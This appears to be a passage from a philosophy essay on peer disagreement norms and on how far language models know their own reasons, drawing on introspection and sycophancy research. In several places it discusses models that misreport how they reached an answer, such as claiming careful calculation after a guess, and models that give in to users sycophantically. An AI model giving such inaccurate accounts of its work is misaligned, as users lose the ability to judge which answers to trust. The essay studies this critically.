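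Ignorance near a boundary, widespread ignorance and unconnected reports are therefore different problems, and a simple accuracy score may not distinguish them. Suppose a model always reports that its grounds are strong, and they are strong in 90 per cent of cases. Its reports will be 90 per cent accurate but contain no information about any particular case. Safety may not expose the problem either, because when the true level is 90, the model's report is correct and would also have been correct at 88 or 92.

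Lindsey proposes a criterion, grounding, that does expose it. Grounding requires a model's description of its internal state to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. He adds a second criterion, internality, which requires that this influence not run through text the model has already written. If a model notices that it has mentioned olives in every sentence and infers that it is preoccupied with olives, its report is grounded but not internal.

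A model's reports about its internal states can seem to be based on those states when they are not. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, models were shown sentences with labels derived from the models' own activations, and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. The labels were related to whether each sentence described something unethical. When Singh and colleagues instead used labels that came from the activations but were unrelated to this, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the most common label. The models had apparently been using the content of the sentences to predict the labels, rather than detecting their own activations.

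People and models both have more than one of these problems. Williamson's argument implies that both are sometimes ignorant near boundaries. Claude Opus 4.1 detected only about a fifth of injected concepts but raised no false alarms, so its ignorance was widespread even though its reports depended on whether a concept had been injected. Models' reports about their own sampling temperature did not depend on the actual setting. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice, and they would presumably have denied it just as firmly if it hadn't.

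The amount of ignorance also depends on where the cases lie. People seldom argue about the clearest cases, so disputes may cluster near the boundary. If 80 per cent of disputes fall evenly between 45 and 55, even a thinker with a margin of 2 can't tell in 40 per cent of that group, which is 32 per cent of all disputes. Someone can therefore know their own mind on most days and still be unable to tell in about a third of their disputes.

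### The case for a special defect

One thinker may be able to use a norm that another can't, even if it isn't transparent to either. On the evenly spread scale, someone with a margin of 2 could use a rule of standing firm from 50 upward 96 per cent of the time, someone with a margin of 25 could use it half the time, and the coin-tosser could never use it. The rule isn't transparent to any of them. If people resemble the first of these thinkers and models resemble the last, it would be odd to say that models have no special problem for their developers to fix.

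Srinivasan allows for this complaint, since she accepts objections to a norm based on how often people can follow it, and the special-defect view can rest entirely on such differences of degree. Merlo goes further in *Privileged access without luminosity*, arguing that Williamson's conclusion still allows us to be right about our own mental states most or even all of the time. If people have such privileged access and models lack it, they differ in a way that Williamson's argument doesn't cover.

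In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) rejects the common remark that we shouldn't expect faithful reports from a machine when people can't give them either. She considers this bad logic, because similar errors in two sets of reports are no reason to think that similar processes produced them. She adds that people can feel the difference between thinking something through and going through the motions, and that this is partly how words like "reasoning" got their meaning.

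Her objection counts against claim 4, since a model's errors may be more frequent or harder to correct if they have a different source from ours. It doesn't affect claim 3, which requires only that both people and models have imprecise or erratic dispositions, for whatever reason.

A model's mistakes about its grounds would be harder to correct if its reports were unconnected with those grounds. A person unsure whether they rushed a sum can think back, and may remember skipping a step. If a model would report careful work whatever it had done, asking it to reconsider will only produce another such report.

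This also affects the people who rely on the reports. Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 questions. Each calculates 90 of the answers, all correctly, and guesses the other 10, getting half of them right. The model always claims to have calculated. Its answers are correct 95 per cent of the time, and the claim doesn't help a user tell which ones are correct. The person admits to 8 of the 10 guesses, of which 4 are right. When the person claims to have calculated, the answer is correct 99 per cent of the time, and when they admit to guessing, it is correct only half the time. Peters worries that explanations from machines will mislead people by prompting expectations that are usually reasonable when another person is speaking.

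### The reply from human ignorance

A defender of the general-predicament argument can answer that this comparison overrates people's introspection. If Schwitzgebel is right about how badly people introspect, our margins are wide too. Some of our reports may not be connected with the relevant state at all. Singh and colleagues cite Asher Koriat's research on people's judgments of how well they have memorised something. These judgments can rest on shallow cues, such as how familiar the material seems, without access to the memory itself.

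Models sometimes give grounded reports about their answers. Lindsey made it appear that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered a question with an out-of-place word, such as "bread". When he asked about the word, the model typically said it was an accident. In another version, he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations at a point before the word. The model then said it had meant to write "bread". The text of the conversation was the same in both versions, so the model must have been drawing on its earlier internal state.

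The injection fooled the model much as a card trick fooled Johansson's participants. Without the injection, the model did better than most of them, but its task was easier, since a word that makes no sense is easier to disown than a photograph of a similar face. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for models' privileged access mixed, and the evidence about people is mixed too.

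This reply is weakest for arithmetic. Someone who has just worked out 17 × 24 can usually say how, while a model may describe long multiplication after using some other method. People's poor record of explaining their choices of stockings and photographs doesn't show that they are as bad as models at explaining their arithmetic.

The defender can also argue that it was a mistake to demand access from anyone, since a speed limit applies even to a driver whose speedometer is broken. A model that keeps its right answers and gives up its wrong ones does what a disagreement norm is meant to achieve, even if it can't explain how. On this view, poor access breaches no norm for people or models, so it isn't a defect that we all share.

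But something can be a defect without breaching a norm. Short sight breaches no norm, but it makes driving harder. Poor access to one's grounds makes it harder to respond well to an objection and to warn other people when a claim is a guess. If a model's access is much worse than a person's, the model is at a disadvantage, even though nobody's access is perfect.

So claim 4 is true if "lack of access" means only a lack of transparency. If it means that the model rarely knows how good its grounds are, claim 4 doesn't follow, and we have to compare models with people one kind of state at a time. That comparison may also change as models become more capable, since the most capable models that Lindsey tested did best overall. But claim 3 would remain true even of a model that was right about itself nearly all the time.

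### 408 or 418

Suppose a user asks a colleague and a language model what 17 × 24 is. Both answer 408, and the user tells each of them that it is 418. The table shows what three norms require, depending on where the answer of 408 came from. The disposition-based norm is the second of Faria's two norms.

| Norm | 408 came from reliable multiplication | 408 was a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Lackey's justificationist norm | Stand firm, if reliability is what justifies an answer | Give way |
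| Knowledge Disagreement Norm | Keep 408, if doing so leaves one with knowledge | Suspend judgment |
| Faria's disposition-based norm | Stand firm, if doing so in such cases normally leads to knowledge | Move towards 418 if the user's dispositions are better, and suspend judgment if they are equally bad |

In this form, each norm requires the same of the colleague and the model. Lackey's norm may treat them differently if justification depends on what a thinker can cite. The colleague can cite the steps of her sum, and so can a model that worked through them in its reasoning. But a model that produced 408 at once, and can't tell how, has almost nothing to cite. On an access internalist's reading, it would have to give way even if it got such products right 999 times in 1,000. Its poor access would then affect both what the norm requires of it and whether it can tell what the norm requires.

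The model also has less of what Lackey calls personal information. The colleague knows that she has slept well and hasn't been drinking. For a model, the nearest equivalents might be its temperature setting and whether anyone has tampered with its activations. In the experiments, models failed to identify their temperature and had trouble distinguishing tampering from a strange prompt.

The KDN doesn't depend on such information. The colleague and the model should each keep 408 if they still know it after hearing the objection, whether or not they can say why. If they no longer know it, either can easily redo the multiplication. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* treats the effort of checking a user's claim as one of four factors in whether a model gives in, and checking a product of two small numbers takes little effort. The KDN is harder to follow in a dispute about an obscure date, where neither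 party can work the answer out again.

To apply Faria's norm, we have to consider how the colleague and the model respond to objections in general. A model that never changes its answers violates the norm by standing firm, even though 408 is right, whereas one that redoes the sum before standing firm complies. The same applies to the colleague, who could also be stubborn or careful.

It can be hard to tell which disposition is at work. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes giving in to please the user from giving in because of uncertainty. Psychologists similarly distinguish people who conform to avoid conflict from those who conform because they think others know better. A model might switch to 418 for either reason, but only in the second case is it responding to the state of its evidence. The user's wording may also matter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language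 models* found that "Are you sure?" acts through attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words, that suppress the model's original correct answer and promote another. Different heads are involved when a user states an opinion. A model could therefore respond sensibly to "It's 418" and badly to "Are you sure?"

False beliefs about oneself can interfere with a good disposition. Srinivasan describes someone who automatically follows the logical rule that anyone who believes one claim, and believes that it implies another, should believe the second. If this person wrongly thinks they don't believe the first claim, they may fail to draw the conclusion. Something similar could happen to a model that multiplies reliably. If a user asks whether it was guessing, the model could write that it was, and then abandon its answer of 408 because of what it wrote.

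If the model would have written that it guessed however it had reached 408, its admission is not evidence that it guessed, and gives neither the user nor the model a reason to doubt 408. The colleague's admission that she rushed the sum is probably connected with what she did, so it is a reason to check. A model with ungrounded reports would do better to ignore them and multiply again.

A disposition-based norm is practical for models because outsiders can test a model's dispositions without asking it about itself. A developer can give it 1,000 multiplication problems, dispute every answer, and count how many right and wrong answers it keeps, which would be impractical with a human colleague. But someone still has to decide how the model should respond to objections that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers no general rule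 for how far a model should revise its answers, and found that reducing sycophancy without settling this makes models less responsive to context in general.

The right disposition may depend on who is objecting. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* suggests that a model assisting a doctor should accept correction more readily than one advising patients, who usually know less about medicine. For the same reason, a model may need to take an objection about a drug dose more seriously from a pharmacist than from a customer, even if its grounds for its answer are equally good in both conversations.
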